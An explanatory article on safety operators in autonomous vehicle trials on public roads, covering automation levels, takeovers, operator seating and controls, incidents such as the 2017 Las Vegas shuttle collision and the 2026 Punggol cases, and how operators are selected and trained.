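# Safety operators and manual takeover in autonomous vehicle trials on public roads

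## What does a safety operator do in an autonomous vehicle trial?

A safety operator is a trained person who supervises an autonomous vehicle during a trial on public roads and can brake, steer or stop it. Other names for the job include safety driver, safety officer, test driver and attendant. Most autonomous shuttles and buses on trial carry one. For nearly all of a trip, the vehicle drives itself while the operator watches it and the road, deciding from moment to moment whether to intervene.

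Two incidents in Punggol, a housing estate in north-east Singapore, show how hard it can be to decide whether to intervene. On 17 January 2026, an operator took control of a vehicle, which then hit a road divider. A review by Singapore's Land Transport Authority (LTA, 2026) concluded that the vehicle would probably have managed safely on its own. On 5 November, another operator added braking and steering as a vehicle passed close to a schoolgirl on a crossing. That incident was still under review a month later, when The Straits Times published *30 self-driving vehicles logged nearly 190,000km on S'pore roads* (2026).

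### The basic terms

The *automated driving system* is the set of sensors, computers and software that steers, accelerates and brakes the vehicle. The field takes its vocabulary from ISO and SAE International's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), which defines such a system as one that can perform the whole task of driving for a sustained period. That task includes steering, controlling speed, watching the surroundings and responding to them, planning manoeuvres and signalling to other road users, but not choosing the destination. Automatic emergency braking, which many ordinary cars have, does not qualify because it acts only for a moment and leaves the driver's role unchanged.

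Developers build most systems for particular roads, speeds, weather and traffic, called the system's *operating limits* (or operational design domain). One example is a city centre with a digital boundary around it.

A vehicle is in *autonomous mode* when the automated driving system has control and in *manual mode* when a person does. ISO and SAE list "autonomous" as a deprecated term, but regulators and companies still use it. In Singapore, a blinking yellow beacon on the vehicle shows other road users that it is in autonomous mode, according to LTA's *Autonomous Vehicles*.

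A *handover* is any transfer of control between vehicle and operator, in either direction. A *takeover* is a handover in which the operator takes control from the system, whether or not the system issued a request. *Disengagement* is a wider term for any exit from autonomous mode, including one that the system starts after a fault. California requires companies that test there to report their disengagements every year. According to the US Department of Transportation's *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with ADS* (2024), the reports cover both technology failures and situations in which the test driver had to take control to stay safe. The number of disengagements alone therefore doesn't show how many were technology failures and how many were interventions by a cautious driver.

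An *emergency stop* is a command, usually a button, that brings the vehicle to a halt as fast as its design allows. On some shuttles it is one of very few controls. The Darwin Autonomous Shuttle, which ran at Harwell in England, had no steering wheel, so its operators worked with a handheld controller and an emergency stop button, as two of them recall in Darwin CAV's *What's it like to operate an autonomous passenger vehicle?*

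### Levels 2, 3 and 4, and why a Level 4 vehicle still carries an operator

ISO and SAE sort driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full). The levels that matter for a safety operator are 2, 3 and 4, which differ in how much work they leave to the person.

At Level 2, the system steers and controls speed. The person is still the driver because they do the rest, including watching for hazards and responding to them the whole time. Many cars on sale offer Level 2 features.

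At Level 3, the system does all the driving within its operating limits. The person may stop supervising but must stay ready for a *request to intervene*, a signal that the system can no longer continue by itself. In the taxonomy's example, a radar sensor fails, and the system issues the request, slows down, and keeps driving for several seconds while the person gets ready to drive.

A Level 4 system does not need a person to take over. If something fails or the vehicle leaves its operating limits, the system itself has to bring the vehicle to a stable stop, which ISO and SAE call a minimal risk condition. A Level 4 shuttle with a fault might switch on its hazard lights, pull over, park and call for help. Designers may prevent people on board from taking control, to reduce the risk of a crash.

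A Level 4 test vehicle carries a safety operator because its level describes what the developer intends to build, not whether the current version works. *Do Tesla FSD Beta Releases Violate Public Road Testing Regulations?* (2021), a JURIST commentary by the law professor William Widen and the engineer Philip Koopman on Tesla's use of its customers as testers, quotes the SAE text on this point. Under that text, a feature's level follows from its "production design intent", and a Level 4 test vehicle does not drop to Level 2 when a test driver supervises it. Widen and Koopman add that a vehicle can be Level 4 without being a particularly competent or safe example of the type. Others may dispute their case against Tesla, but the SAE passage is clear and applies to any prototype shuttle.

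The developer and the regulator use a trial to find out whether the system works as intended. Until they know, the operator stands in for the part of the system that nobody has yet shown to work. SAE's *J3018* (2020), a guidance document on testing prototypes in mixed traffic, calls this role the "in-vehicle fallback test driver".

Singapore's Land Transport Authority (LTA) sets out the steps for running a vehicle without a safety operator. The applicant needs a vehicle model with at least a year's record in similar service elsewhere. The vehicle must pass a closed-circuit test and a demonstration at the site. LTA then reviews the applicant's documents, assesses how well it can manage vehicles remotely, and collects data while the vehicle runs on the actual route for a period. The safety operator stays on board throughout this period, ready to intervene.

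Although the vehicle is designed for Level 4, the operator has to watch the road as constantly as a Level 2 driver does. Because the finished product is supposed to cope without human help, the operator cannot count on a warning before every failure.

### Takeovers with and without a request

When the system detects a problem and issues a takeover request, the operator no longer has to judge whether a takeover is necessary, which is the hardest part of the task. The operator still has to look up, work out the traffic situation, take the controls and drive, and this can still go badly.

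In an unprompted takeover, the system gives no signal because it has not detected a problem. The sensors may have missed a cyclist, or the software may have misclassified something and planned a path that it rates as safe. The operator has to notice the problem from the view through the windscreen or the way the vehicle moves, judge whether the system will deal with it, and then act, all while the hazard gets closer.

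Faults are hard to notice partly because a vehicle can behave strangely for a good reason. It may swerve or brake for an object that its sensors have detected but the operator has not seen. On 17 January the operator intervened after the vehicle moved into another lane for no obvious reason. Operators would not mistake a correct manoeuvre for a fault if they intervened only when the vehicle issued a request.

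In an interview, the Darwin operators say they have to think two steps ahead. A bus driver who sees something unexpected simply reacts to it, but a shuttle operator has to predict how the shuttle will react and then decide whether that reaction needs a response. The interview comes from the company that ran the service and is cheerful in tone, but the difficulty is part of the job, whoever does it.

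Boredom makes it even harder for operators to notice faults. According to *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety*, an essay on supervised driving features, it has been clear since about 1950 that even trained operators struggle to pay attention to dull tasks, and people soon become less vigilant when the automation they supervise works well. The essay is about Level 2 cars, but trial operators have the same supervisory task. As the software in a trial improves, the operator sees fewer faults and has less reason to expect the next one.

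### One working day

Safety operators in Singapore have had to correct the impression that they "sit there and do nothing", a phrase from the headline of CNA's *Autonomous vehicle safety operators debunk misconceptions* (September 2026). The Straits Times' *No hands on steering wheel, but fully alert*, published the same month, described the routine of Sherman Seng, a 24-year-old operator at Zig Driverless, a unit of the Singapore transport company ComfortDelGro.

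The day begins at about 8am with vehicle checks, cleaning and a team briefing. Seng then drives the vehicle in manual mode to the pick-up point in Punggol, where passenger rides start at 9.30am. Once the shuttle is driving itself, he keeps his hands off the wheel. He watches how it drives and records mistakes such as abrupt braking, sharp turns, failure to turn on its hazard lights at a pick-up point, or indecision about giving way to oncoming traffic. Few of these mistakes would justify a takeover, but they matter because engineers can fix them.

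Seng must also be ready to take control at any time and to fix minor technical problems. He deals with passengers too, including a family who insisted on boarding with a child under 1.35 metres tall and no booster seat. He found the long hours of sitting hard at first, and now gets up to stretch every two hours. His shift usually ends at about 6.30pm.

After the rides, operators give feedback to the engineering team. They also try new software versions on a test vehicle before the company installs them on passenger shuttles. In November 2026, for example, a ComfortDelGro shuttle stopped inside a yellow box, the part of a junction that traffic must keep clear. The operator on board promptly reported it, and the company began adjusting the software, according to Stomp's *CDG autonomous vehicle stops in yellow box in Punggol*.

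Sarah Ahmad, who supervises safety operators at the ride-hailing company Grab, told The Straits Times that operators are not supposed to touch the steering wheel or brakes while the vehicle drives, and that she needed time to get used to this. In an emergency, operators must overcome this habit and take control immediately.

ComfortDelGro's fleet manager, William Tan, oversees five vehicles and 12 safety operators from a control centre, so the company employs more than two operators for every vehicle. At the trial stage, autonomous vehicles do not ease Singapore's shortage of workers, because every shuttle still needs a person on board, although LTA's *Fact or Fiction* (2026) presents them as a help with the shortage.

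### The Punggol trial

Grab runs some of the Punggol shuttles with a driving system from WeRide, and ComfortDelGro runs the others with one from Pony.ai. Both developers are Chinese. The shuttles link homes to railway stations, shops and a clinic, on loops that take about half an hour to an hour.

LTA's *New Autonomous Shuttle Services to be Progressively Deployed in Punggol* (2025) laid out the stages in advance. Each vehicle first had to pass a test on a closed track. The Straits Times' *ComfortDelGro to test self-driving shuttles in Punggol* (2025) explains that this test checks how the vehicle reacts to stationary and moving obstacles and whether it can make an emergency stop. The vehicles then ran on public roads without passengers while the companies mapped the routes and calibrated the sensors, and the operators got to know the local traffic and the vehicle's behaviour. The collision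 of 17 January happened during this stage of ComfortDelGro's programme and interrupted it for about two weeks.

Invited residents then rode for free, with an operator behind the wheel. By early March 2026, about 740 people had ridden Grab's shuttles, which had driven more than 25,000 km in autonomous mode, according to LTA's *Autonomous Shuttle Services in Punggol Open for Public Rides* (2026). ComfortDelGro reached the same stage in April with five vehicles, according to The Straits Times' *ComfortDelGro rolls out invitational rides on its autonomous shuttle service in Punggol* (2026).

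| | Grab | ComfortDelGro |
|---|---|---|
| Driving system | WeRide | Pony.ai |
| Shuttles in Punggol | 10 | 5 |
| Planned routes | Loops of 10 km and 12 km | Loop of 12 km |
| First invited rides | 12 January 2026 | 7 April 2026 |
| First public rides | 1 April 2026 | 22 June 2026 |
| Rides, January to September 2026 | 21,900 | 12,800 |
| Distance, January to September 2026 | 123,000 km | 54,400 km |

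The original plan for the last stage was a paid service open to everyone, still with operators on board at all times. LTA opened the rides to the public but postponed the flat S$4 fare it had expected Grab to charge from the middle of 2026. Passengers wanted more direct trips and a choice of where to get on and off. LTA's *Service Enhancements to Autonomous Shuttle Services in Punggol* (2026) announced that Grab would first pilot an on-demand service between existing stops, and that rides on the fixed routes would stay free.

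That change brought testing back to streets where the public was already riding. CNA's *Punggol residents concerned about AV safety after two near misses* reports that both vehicles involved in near misses on 5 November, one from each company, were testing new routes for on-demand services. An operator in Punggol may therefore know a fixed loop well after months of passenger service but have little experience of how the same vehicle handles a turn on a new route.

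## Where is the operator placed, and which controls are within reach?

An operator's position determines what they can see, and they can respond only with the controls within reach. Converted cars and buses keep a driver's seat with a wheel and pedals. Some purpose-built shuttles have no wheel or pedals, so an attendant stands in the cabin with a handheld controller and stop buttons on the wall. Tesla has put a safety monitor in the front passenger seat of its robotaxis. Any of these vehicles can also carry a second crew member.

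| Position | View | Possible actions | Before an input takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver's seat | Forward, with mirrors | Brake, accelerate, steer, sound the horn | Hands or feet reach the controls |
| Standing in a shuttle with no driver's seat | Through the windows, wherever the attendant faces | Stop with a wall button; drive or sound the horn with a controller | Reach the button, or pick up the controller and switch to manual mode |
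| Front passenger seat | Forward, with mirrors angled for somebody else | Stop the car; ask remote staff for help | Press a button or tap a screen; to steer, change seats |
| Crew of two | The operator's view plus a second pair of eyes | The same as for one operator | The second person speaks, then the operator acts |

### The driver's seat

In Punggol, the operator sits behind the wheel. MultiCAV, a British project that ran an automated electric minibus in Oxfordshire in 2023, used the same layout. Flower, Calvert and Parkhurst (2024), in *Experiences of the Safety Operator Role in the MultiCAV Project*, interviewed the six bus drivers who supervised the minibus. It was a model already approved for passenger service, with an added driving system from the company Fusion Processing. Its longer route, between a business park and Didcot Parkway station, had large roundabouts, traffic lights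 and a stretch at up to 40 mph. On a road like that, an operator may need to steer around a hazard or accelerate away from it, which is not possible with only a stop button.

On-board operators in Hong Kong's main robotaxi trial must sit in the driver's seat. The Transport Department's *Conditions of Pilot Licence* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, requires the operator to watch the vehicle and its surroundings from that seat and to override the system when necessary, taking control "in whole or in part". The operator must also drive whenever autonomous mode ends.

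Partial control might mean that the operator can press the brake while the system keeps steering. On another vehicle, pressing the brake might end autonomous mode, and an operator who only meant to slow down would then have to steer as well. Operators therefore need to know what each input does on the vehicle they are supervising.

The Hong Kong cars are left-hand drive, but traffic there drives on the left, so the operator sits on the kerb side. This gives the operator a good view of anyone stepping off the pavement but a poorer view past the vehicle in front.

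The driver's seat gives the operator the widest choice of actions, including some that can cause a collision. The January collision in Punggol, for example, followed a takeover. An operator who has only a stop button can't cause a collision by steering.

### A standing attendant with a controller

The Arma, a small electric shuttle made by the French company Navya, had no steering wheel, brake pedal or accelerator. It carried up to 15 people, and its two ends were identical, so either could be the front. Keolis North America, a public transport company, ran one in Las Vegas from October 2017. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, examined the shuttle after a collision. The agency's report, *Low-Speed Collision Between Truck-Tractor and Autonomous Shuttle*, describes the controls in unusual detail.

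Two emergency stop buttons were on the wall opposite the doors. Pressing either one turned off the motor, applied three types of brakes and switched on the hazard lights. The attendant did not have to change modes first. The buttons were close by and simple to use, although a sudden stop can throw standing passengers off balance and surprise a driver behind.

For almost everything else, the attendant needed a handheld controller. Pressing its "operator presence" button switched the shuttle to manual mode. The attendant could then steer, sound the horn, signal a turn, and open or close the doors. Letting go of the main control button applied the emergency brake, so the shuttle would stop if the attendant dropped the controller. The attendant pressed two buttons to return to autonomous mode.

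Attendants used the controller for slow, planned jobs such as loading the shuttle onto a tow truck, parking it, or driving it around a stopped vehicle in its way. The shuttle could not leave its mapped path by itself. An intercom connected the attendant to Navya's control centre in Lyon, France, where staff could watch live video from the shuttle.

### The Las Vegas collision of 8 November 2017

The collision happened on the shuttle's first day of carrying the public. Shortly after noon, the shuttle turned onto South 6th Street with seven passengers and an attendant on board. A delivery truck ahead of it was backing into an alley.

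The shuttle's sensors detected the truck at 45 m and tracked it continuously. The shuttle began braking 30 m from the truck. Its software was set to stop 3 m short of any obstacle. When the shuttle was 3.1 m away and moving at less than 1 mph, the attendant pressed an emergency stop button as a precaution. By then the automated driving system had done nearly all the braking, so the button made almost no difference to where the shuttle stopped. These figures come from Navya's own incident report, which the NTSB found consistent with video from the shuttle and from a separate camera that Keolis had installed.

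As the truck kept approaching, the attendant and passengers waved to its driver, and the attendant struck the window with his palm. Eleven seconds after the shuttle stopped, the truck's right front tyre hit it. Nobody was hurt, and both vehicles stayed in service.

The truck driver had seen the shuttle coming and assumed it would stop a reasonable distance away. He looked left, saw a pedestrian in the alley and waited for them to clear it. His truck hit the shuttle as he turned his attention back to the right. Police cited him for backing into an exit-only alley.

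The driver of an ordinary car in the shuttle's position would probably have sounded the horn or backed up. The attendant needed the controller to do either, and it was in an enclosed storage space at one end of the passenger compartment. To move the shuttle, he would have had to fetch the controller, switch to manual mode, check that the street was clear and drive. He would presumably also have had to restart the motor, because he had just pressed a button that turned it off. He told investigators that he considered manual mode but had very little time.

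Eleven seconds is little time for all of that, but it is enough to sound a horn if the attendant is already holding the controller. The NTSB likewise said that poor access to the controller limited the attendant's ability to get the truck driver's attention.

According to the NTSB, the probable cause was the truck driver's backing into the alley and his expectation that the shuttle would stop far enough away for him to finish. It named one contributing cause, which was that the attendant was not in a position to take manual control in an emergency. After the collision, Keolis began requiring attendants to take the controller out of storage at the start of each trip and keep it available throughout.

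When Keolis applied to import the shuttle, it told the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US vehicle safety regulator, that the vehicle was fully equipped for manual use. It also said that trained drivers would be on board whenever the shuttle ran, in a position to take control if needed. After the collision, the attendant told investigators that manual mode was not designed or intended for emergencies, which was consistent with the policy Keolis reported to the NTSB.

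Both of Keolis's statements could be literally true, since an attendant with enough time could take control and drive around a parked van. But a regulator who reads that someone can take control "if needed" will probably think of an emergency, which the policy excluded. As the NTSB describes it, the new rule covered where attendants should keep the controller, but not whether they should use it in an emergency.

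### A monitor in the front passenger seat

Tesla began offering robotaxi rides in Austin, Texas, in June 2025 with nobody in the driver's seat and an employee, called a safety monitor, in the front passenger seat. The monitor could see the road much as a driver would, but had no pedals or steering wheel. Electrek (2025), an electric-vehicle news site that has been critical of Tesla's robotaxis, described monitors with their fingers on a switch that would stop the car. Fortune (2025) reported that videos from the launch showed some cars driving erratically and breaking traffic laws even with a monitor aboard.

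A stop control is sometimes enough to prevent a collision. Futurism described a video in which a Tesla was turning to drop off a passenger while a delivery truck reversed into the same spot. The monitor tapped "Stop In Lane" on the touchscreen, and the car stopped before it hit the truck. This worked because much of the danger came from the car's own movement. In Las Vegas, the shuttle had already stopped and the truck was still moving, so the attendant's stop buttons could no longer help.

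A stop control doesn't help when a car is stuck, either. Jalopnik's *Tesla's Austin Robotaxi Rollout Is About Looking Good And Little Else* describes a ride, filmed by the investment firm ARK Invest, in which the car could not complete a left turn into a car park. Traffic was light, but the monitor had to get out in the middle of the road to reach the driver's seat and make the turn manually.

Whatever Tesla's reasons for leaving the driver's seat empty, the same employee could have braked, steered or accelerated from there. Electrek called the arrangement "purely for optics", but that is a guess about motives. Testing this way can also be justified, because the finished service is supposed to run with an empty driver's seat.

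Electrek reported that Tesla moved its monitors to the driver's seat when the service expanded to highways on 1 September 2025. A car that stops in its lane on a highway risks a high-speed collision from behind, so a monitor on highways needs controls beyond a stop button. Electrek considered the added risk of having monitors in the passenger seat limited while the cars stayed on slower streets.

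### When the person with the controls is somewhere else

A monitor who can't drive the car may have to ask someone else to take control. Electrek (2026) described two crashes that followed such requests. In July 2025, a monitor asked for support because the car would not move forward. A remote operator took control, accelerated, turned left, drove over a kerb and hit a metal fence at 8 mph. In January 2026, another monitor asked for help with navigation, and the remote operator drove into a temporary construction barricade at 9 mph. Electrek counted a crash in Houston as the third with a remote operator in control.

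Three crashes are too few to estimate a rate. But in the two that began with a call, the person who could see the street directly had to hand over control to someone who relied on cameras and a network connection. Navya could have driven its Las Vegas shuttle from Lyon but chose not to, because the network delay would have made remote driving unsafe.

Hong Kong now allows cars numbered 1 to 20 in the airport trial to run with a remote operator and nobody on board on a set route on the Airport Island. At most three cars may be in autonomous mode there at once, and each remote operator may monitor only one car. On the trial's routes in Tung Chung and Sunny Bay, the same cars must have an operator in the driver's seat. Each month, the company must report takeovers by remote and on-board operators separately, along with a summary of data transmission delays.

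In August 2026, Hong Kong licensed a trial of four cars between two railway stations, each with an operator on board, according to Xinhua's *Hong Kong issues pilot licence for autonomous vehicle trial* (2026). GeekRadar's *Uber’s Lucid robotaxi starts testing with the driver’s seat empty* (2026) reported that the robotaxi developer Nuro and its partner Uber began tests in the San Francisco Bay Area three months later with the driver's seat empty. Tesla had already run some Austin rides with no monitor in the car. BGR's *Tesla's Robotaxis No Longer Have Safety Drivers In This US City* mentions a car that appeared to follow one of them, though nobody had officially confirmed its purpose. The Austin cars still had steering wheels, but their software reportedly ignored passengers' steering input. An operator in such a car would need to know whether the wheel was working before relying on it.

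US regulators are clearing the way for robotaxis without steering wheels and eventually without brake pedals, according to ABC News' *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels* (2026). A safety operator in such a prototype will have a job more like the Las Vegas attendant's than a bus driver's.

### One operator or two

On MultiCAV's first service, two drivers were on board for each shift and took turns supervising for an hour or two at a time. The one who was not in the driving position helped the other and answered passengers' questions. Using two drivers increases wage costs, but the one supervising is rested and can leave the passengers to the other.

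A lone shuttle attendant has to watch the road and attend to passengers. One operator on the Darwin shuttle at Harwell, which Navya also built, at first concentrated so hard on the road that he did not hear passengers. Darwin CAV reports that he has since mastered talking while he watches the road, but his experience doesn't show how much of his attention the conversation takes.

By MultiCAV's second service, most of the six drivers felt confident enough to work alone, though they wanted frequent crew changes and rest periods. The bus company agreed to let them choose whether to work alone or in pairs. No driver reported difficulty concentrating, and neither service had a safety incident or near miss.

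This is encouraging but weak evidence for using a single operator. Flower and colleagues relied on interviews and acknowledged that they had no objective measures such as takeover times or eye tracking. The services ran for only 12 weeks in total. People often don't notice their own lapses of attention. The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 had a single operator, who was looking away from the road. A company that sets its crew size by what operators prefer should at least check how well they watch the road.

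A second crew member usually has no controls. If they see a cyclist first, they have to warn the operator, who then has to understand the warning, find the cyclist and act. In a sudden emergency this may take too long. The second crew member is probably more useful for keeping the operator rested and free of distractions than for catching a hazard at the last moment.

Hong Kong's rules allow for another kind of pair, with one operator in the driver's seat and the other in a control centre. Both can override the system, so they need to know which of them is driving. The licence requires them to stay in close communication.

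### Which protections can disappear in manual mode

In autonomous mode, software may limit a shuttle's speed, keep it on a mapped path and brake when the sensors detect an obstacle. Depending on the design, an operator who takes control may lose any of these protections, even when taking over to make the vehicle safer.

On 16 December 2021, an Olli, a small electric shuttle from the US company Local Motors, crashed in Whitby, Ontario. According to the police statement in Today's Northumberland's *Durham Police* (2022), it lost control, veered across the opposite lane, left the road and hit a tree. The safety attendant, who was 23 and alone on board, had life-threatening injuries. Durham Region Transit (2022) later said that the attendant was expected to recover fully, and confirmed that the shuttle had been out of service and in manual mode.

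Because the Whitby shuttle was in manual mode when it crashed, the hazard mitigation systems designed for autonomous mode were disabled, police said in a statement quoted by Global News. Those systems had often stopped the shuttle abruptly when its radar and lidar (laser distance sensors) detected an obstruction, according to insauga's *Whitby autonomous bus was in manual mode at the time of crash*.

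In Electric Autonomy Canada's *What autonomous shuttle setbacks in Whitby and Toronto tell us about safety* (2022), a Durham Region spokesperson said the crash was not a failure of the collision avoidance technology. This is fair in that the technology was off, but the vehicle's designers had chosen to have it off in manual mode. The automatic stops might not have prevented the crash anyway, because braking for a tree does not restore control of a vehicle that has already veered off the road. The attendant was moving an empty shuttle, not reacting to a fault, so the crash is evidence about manual mode and not about emergency takeovers.

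Switching to manual control can also raise the speed limit. Toronto tested an Olli 2.0, from the same maker and operating company as the Whitby shuttle, in the West Rouge neighbourhood. According to the City of Toronto's *West Rouge Automated Shuttle Trial Case Study* (2022), it could travel at up to 20 km/h in automated mode and 40 km/h under manual control. Doubling the speed quadruples a vehicle's kinetic energy. If the Whitby shuttle had the same limits, its attendant could drive it twice as fast as the automated driving system could, and without automatic braking for obstacles.

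Automatic braking can stay active while an operator controls the vehicle manually. On 26 August 2021, a Toyota e-Palette shuttle under an operator's control hit a visually impaired athlete in the Paralympic village in Tokyo. According to the analysis Toyota (2021) published four days later, the shuttle was turning right at an intersection when it detected a person and stopped. The operator judged that it was safe to continue, set the shuttle moving again, checked the surroundings and began to slow down manually. The sensors then detected the athlete approaching, and the automatic brakes came on. The operator also applied the emergency brakes, but the shuttle hit the athlete before it could stop.

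The athlete, the judo competitor Aramitsu Kitazono, suffered cuts and bruises and had to withdraw from an event, according to BBC's *Tokyo 2020*. The operator had been controlling the shuttle with a joystick, and Toyota's chief executive, Akio Toyoda, suggested that this might have contributed to the accident, as Collie reported for the motoring site CarExpert. In its analysis, Toyota did not single out the joystick and gave more weight to the intersection, which had no traffic signals and only two people guiding pedestrians and vehicles. The company promised to improve the system for manual driving, which suggests it thought the controls could be better.

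When the service resumed on 31 August, Toyota now had operators control acceleration, braking and stopping manually. Each vehicle had a larger crew and a louder warning sound, and the number of guides at the village's intersections rose from six to more than 20.

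## How are operators chosen and trained, and what shows that they are ready?

Trial companies often recruit safety operators from people who already drive for a living, then teach them how a particular vehicle drives itself. A recruit's driving record is easy to check, but it is harder to show that a good driver will also be good at supervising the vehicle, when they may do nothing for an hour and then have seconds to decide whether to act.

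### What the guidance recommends

The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium's *AVSC Best Practice for In-Vehicle Fallback Test Driver Selection, Training, and Oversight* (2019) describes a programme that runs from the first interview to refresher courses. The consortium is an industry group run under SAE. Its advice is voluntary and covers Level 4 and Level 5 test vehicles.

| Stage | What happens | Check |
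|---|---|---|
| Selection | Interviews, drug test, checks of driving and criminal records | Basic driving assessment |
| Basic driver training | Manual driving, including stopping distances and evasive manoeuvres | Written exam and driving demonstration |
| System training | Classroom lessons, then scenarios and faults on a closed course | Written test and closed-course assessment |
| First public-road runs | Supervised operation, sometimes starting as the second crew member | Experienced staff verify skills in increasingly complex traffic |
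| Continuing training | Refreshers, and remedial training where skills have slipped | Periodic re-evaluation |

Operators should pass the tests that follow system training before they supervise a vehicle on public roads. Candidates need at least three years' driving experience and no serious violations, such as drink-driving or street racing, in the previous three years. The consortium also wants companies to assess candidates' mindset. Candidates should be interested in new technology without being naively confident in it, and they should expect the system to fail, even after a long run without faults.

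In the classroom, trainees learn the strengths and weaknesses of each type of sensor so that they can adjust how much they trust the system to the conditions. They also learn to recognise whether the system is engaged, because an operator who gets this wrong may believe the system is driving when neither it nor the operator is.

SAE International (2020) incorporated the consortium's advice into J3018, its guidance on testing prototypes, and upgraded the document from an information report to a recommended practice. The December 2020 edition is the current one.

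BSI, Britain's national standards body, offers a free guide called *Safety operators in automated vehicle testing and trialling* (PAS 1884, 2021). Its training topics include expected and unexpected vehicle behaviour, the trial route, the points where control changes hands, and the conditions for abandoning a run. It also covers skills tests, refresher training, and records of training and performance. BSI does not intend the guide as a certification scheme and endorses no particular course, so a company can follow it closely without giving its operators a qualification that another employer could recognise.

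The UK government's *Code of Practice*, last updated in November 2023, makes the trial organiser responsible for operators' competence. An operator on a public road must hold the right category of licence, and the government strongly recommends several years' experience with that type of vehicle. The code describes switching between manual and autonomous mode as a particularly important part of training. It adds no legal requirements, but a company's failure to follow it may be relevant to liability in court.

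### MultiCAV's training took less than two days

MultiCAV, the Oxfordshire minibus trial, shows what a company might do in practice. Its first service ran for five weeks on a 12-minute circuit of a business park with a 20 mph limit, and its second ran for seven weeks on a longer route to Didcot Parkway station. Flower and colleagues interviewed the trainer once and each of the six drivers twice, once towards the end of each service.

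The bus company, First Bus, advertised the job on a depot noticeboard. It compared applicants' driving experience, their collisions over the previous five years and the number of complaints from the public. The six it chose had driven buses for between 4 and 16 years. First Bus also looked for a positive attitude to the trial. An enthusiast can be a vigilant operator, but a positive attitude doesn't show that someone expects the system to fail, so the company would need to check for vigilance separately.

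Fusion Processing, the system's developer, trained the drivers. They first spent two or three hours with the bus on a former airfield. They then spent a morning in class learning about the sensors, the daily checks, the screens, and how the bus would behave at different junctions and crossings. The trainers put the class second because they thought the explanations would mean more to people who had already felt the bus drive itself. After the class, the drivers had four hours on the real route.

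The six drivers shared the track and road sessions. If they divided the time equally, each spent about 20 to 30 minutes at the wheel on the track and 40 minutes on the road, or roughly an hour of hands-on practice before the service began.

Drivers took no formal test. Completing at least two loops of the route in the driving seat counted as showing enough understanding of the bus, though the trainer would have held back anyone who worried him. Two loops took under half an hour. They can show that someone knows how to start the system, supervise it and take back control in ordinary traffic, but a sudden, dangerous fault is unlikely to occur in that time, so they show much less about how the person would respond to one.

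The trainer made clear that safety came first and told drivers to take control whenever they were in doubt. But he also said that Fusion liked the bus to be in autonomous mode as much as possible, and he encouraged the drivers to relax and override it less often during their tense first loops. A new operator who hears both messages may be unsure how much doubt justifies taking control.

### Trust grew and takeovers fell

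At first some drivers were frightened. One, scared by how quickly the bus accelerated, took control at every junction and roundabout. Several disliked the bus's position on the road, which was sometimes very close to the kerb and sometimes too wide on a left turn. One driver needed two or three weeks, or four to six working days, to feel comfortable.

Three drivers recalled taking over two to four times a run during the first service, not counting the places that always needed manual driving. For the second service, one driver estimated one or two takeovers per circuit, which took about 40 minutes. These figures suggest that takeovers fell from one every three to six minutes to one every 20 to 40 minutes. Because they are a few people's recollections of different roads, the direction of the change is more reliable than its size.

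The fall in takeovers has at least three possible explanations. The software improved between the services, and the drivers learned the system's driving style, so they stopped mistaking it for a fault. They may also have become too trusting. A count of takeovers can't distinguish between these explanations, so a falling count doesn't prove that a company's operators are getting better.

Drivers sometimes took over for reasons unrelated to danger. By the second service, they knew where the bus tended to brake harshly, such as the entrance to an old power station, and some took over beforehand to spare passengers the harsh braking. In busy traffic, they took over so that the bus would not hold up the vehicles behind. Both are good bus driving, but they make the takeover count harder to interpret and prevent engineers from seeing what the bus would have done. If operators record a reason for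 each takeover, analysts can at least separate takeovers made for comfort from those made for safety.

The drivers also learned to wait before taking over. One said that if the bus veered off course, he let it continue until it began to cross the white line. If it came out of a junction on the wrong side of the road, he let it correct itself when there was no other traffic and took control when there was. In another account, the bus went up on the kerb at a roundabout. The driver did not take over immediately, because the bus often went close to the kerb and usually corrected itself.

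The drivers had some reason to wait, because they had watched the bus recover many times, but they had learned a different rule in training. Waiting until the bus crosses the line may be fine on an empty business park road, but it leaves very little margin when a lorry is approaching at 40 mph. The project evidently did not count mounting a kerb as a safety incident or a near miss, since it recorded none of either.

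Flower and colleagues recommended that future courses spend more time on how the vehicle positions itself in the lane. They also wanted clearer teaching about responsibility. Some drivers thought they were entirely responsible for the bus in autonomous mode, while one thought the system shared responsibility because it was doing the driving.

The drivers kept learning after the course. Fusion's staff were on the bus most days during the first service, and the drivers could ask them what the system could and could not do. One driver called this a massive help. A company that copied the two-day course without the engineers would give its operators considerably less training than MultiCAV did.

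The researchers had only interviews, with no measured takeover times, and their university was a partner in the project. The drivers enjoyed the work and were keen to continue, which may have biased their answers, although they also described their fears and the bus's faults. The study is good evidence that experienced bus drivers can learn to operate such a vehicle quickly and feel ready, but it doesn't show whether these drivers would have responded fast enough in an emergency.

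### Some skills come only with experience of the route

*Autonomous Shuttle Operation for Vulnerable Populations* (Zhong, Tian and colleagues, 2024) describes a 13-week US pilot in which four operators also learned much of the job on the road. The shuttle braked sharply when it lost its precise satellite positioning, and it sometimes registered steam from manholes as a solid obstacle. As the operators came to recognise these patterns, they began taking manual control before a problem occurred.

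New operators need supervised time on the actual route, or at least a good list of its trouble spots from previous operators. A general course could explain why steam interferes with a laser sensor, but it wouldn't cover which manholes on the route produce steam.

The pilot also shows why training has to cover the return to autonomous mode. After driving around an obstacle, the operator had to bring the shuttle within three metres of its programmed route and point it within 10 degrees of the right direction. If the positioning system had failed and the operator hadn't noticed, switching back could cause an emergency stop or a sharp turn. In one severe case, faulty path planning made the shuttle swerve nearly 45 degrees and almost threw the operator off his seat.

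Zhong and colleagues had to rely on the operators' observations because the manufacturer refused to release its operating data. As with MultiCAV, their account is useful for deciding what to teach but can't show how well the operators performed.

### ComfortDelGro's 21 days in Guangzhou

ComfortDelGro's first operators had much longer training. According to The Straits Times, the company's five operators in April 2026 included taxi drivers, private-hire drivers and driving instructors. They spent 21 days with Pony.ai in Guangzhou, China, practising in real traffic to learn how the vehicle behaved. Traffic keeps to the right in Guangzhou but to the left in Singapore, so the operators still had to learn how the vehicle behaved on Punggol's roads.

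After the January collision, in which an operator took over from a vehicle that had responded correctly to an object, Pony.ai gave all the operators a week-long in-person refresher course. ComfortDelGro began monitoring their behaviour more closely. The company and LTA reviewed the procedures for switching between autonomous and manual driving.

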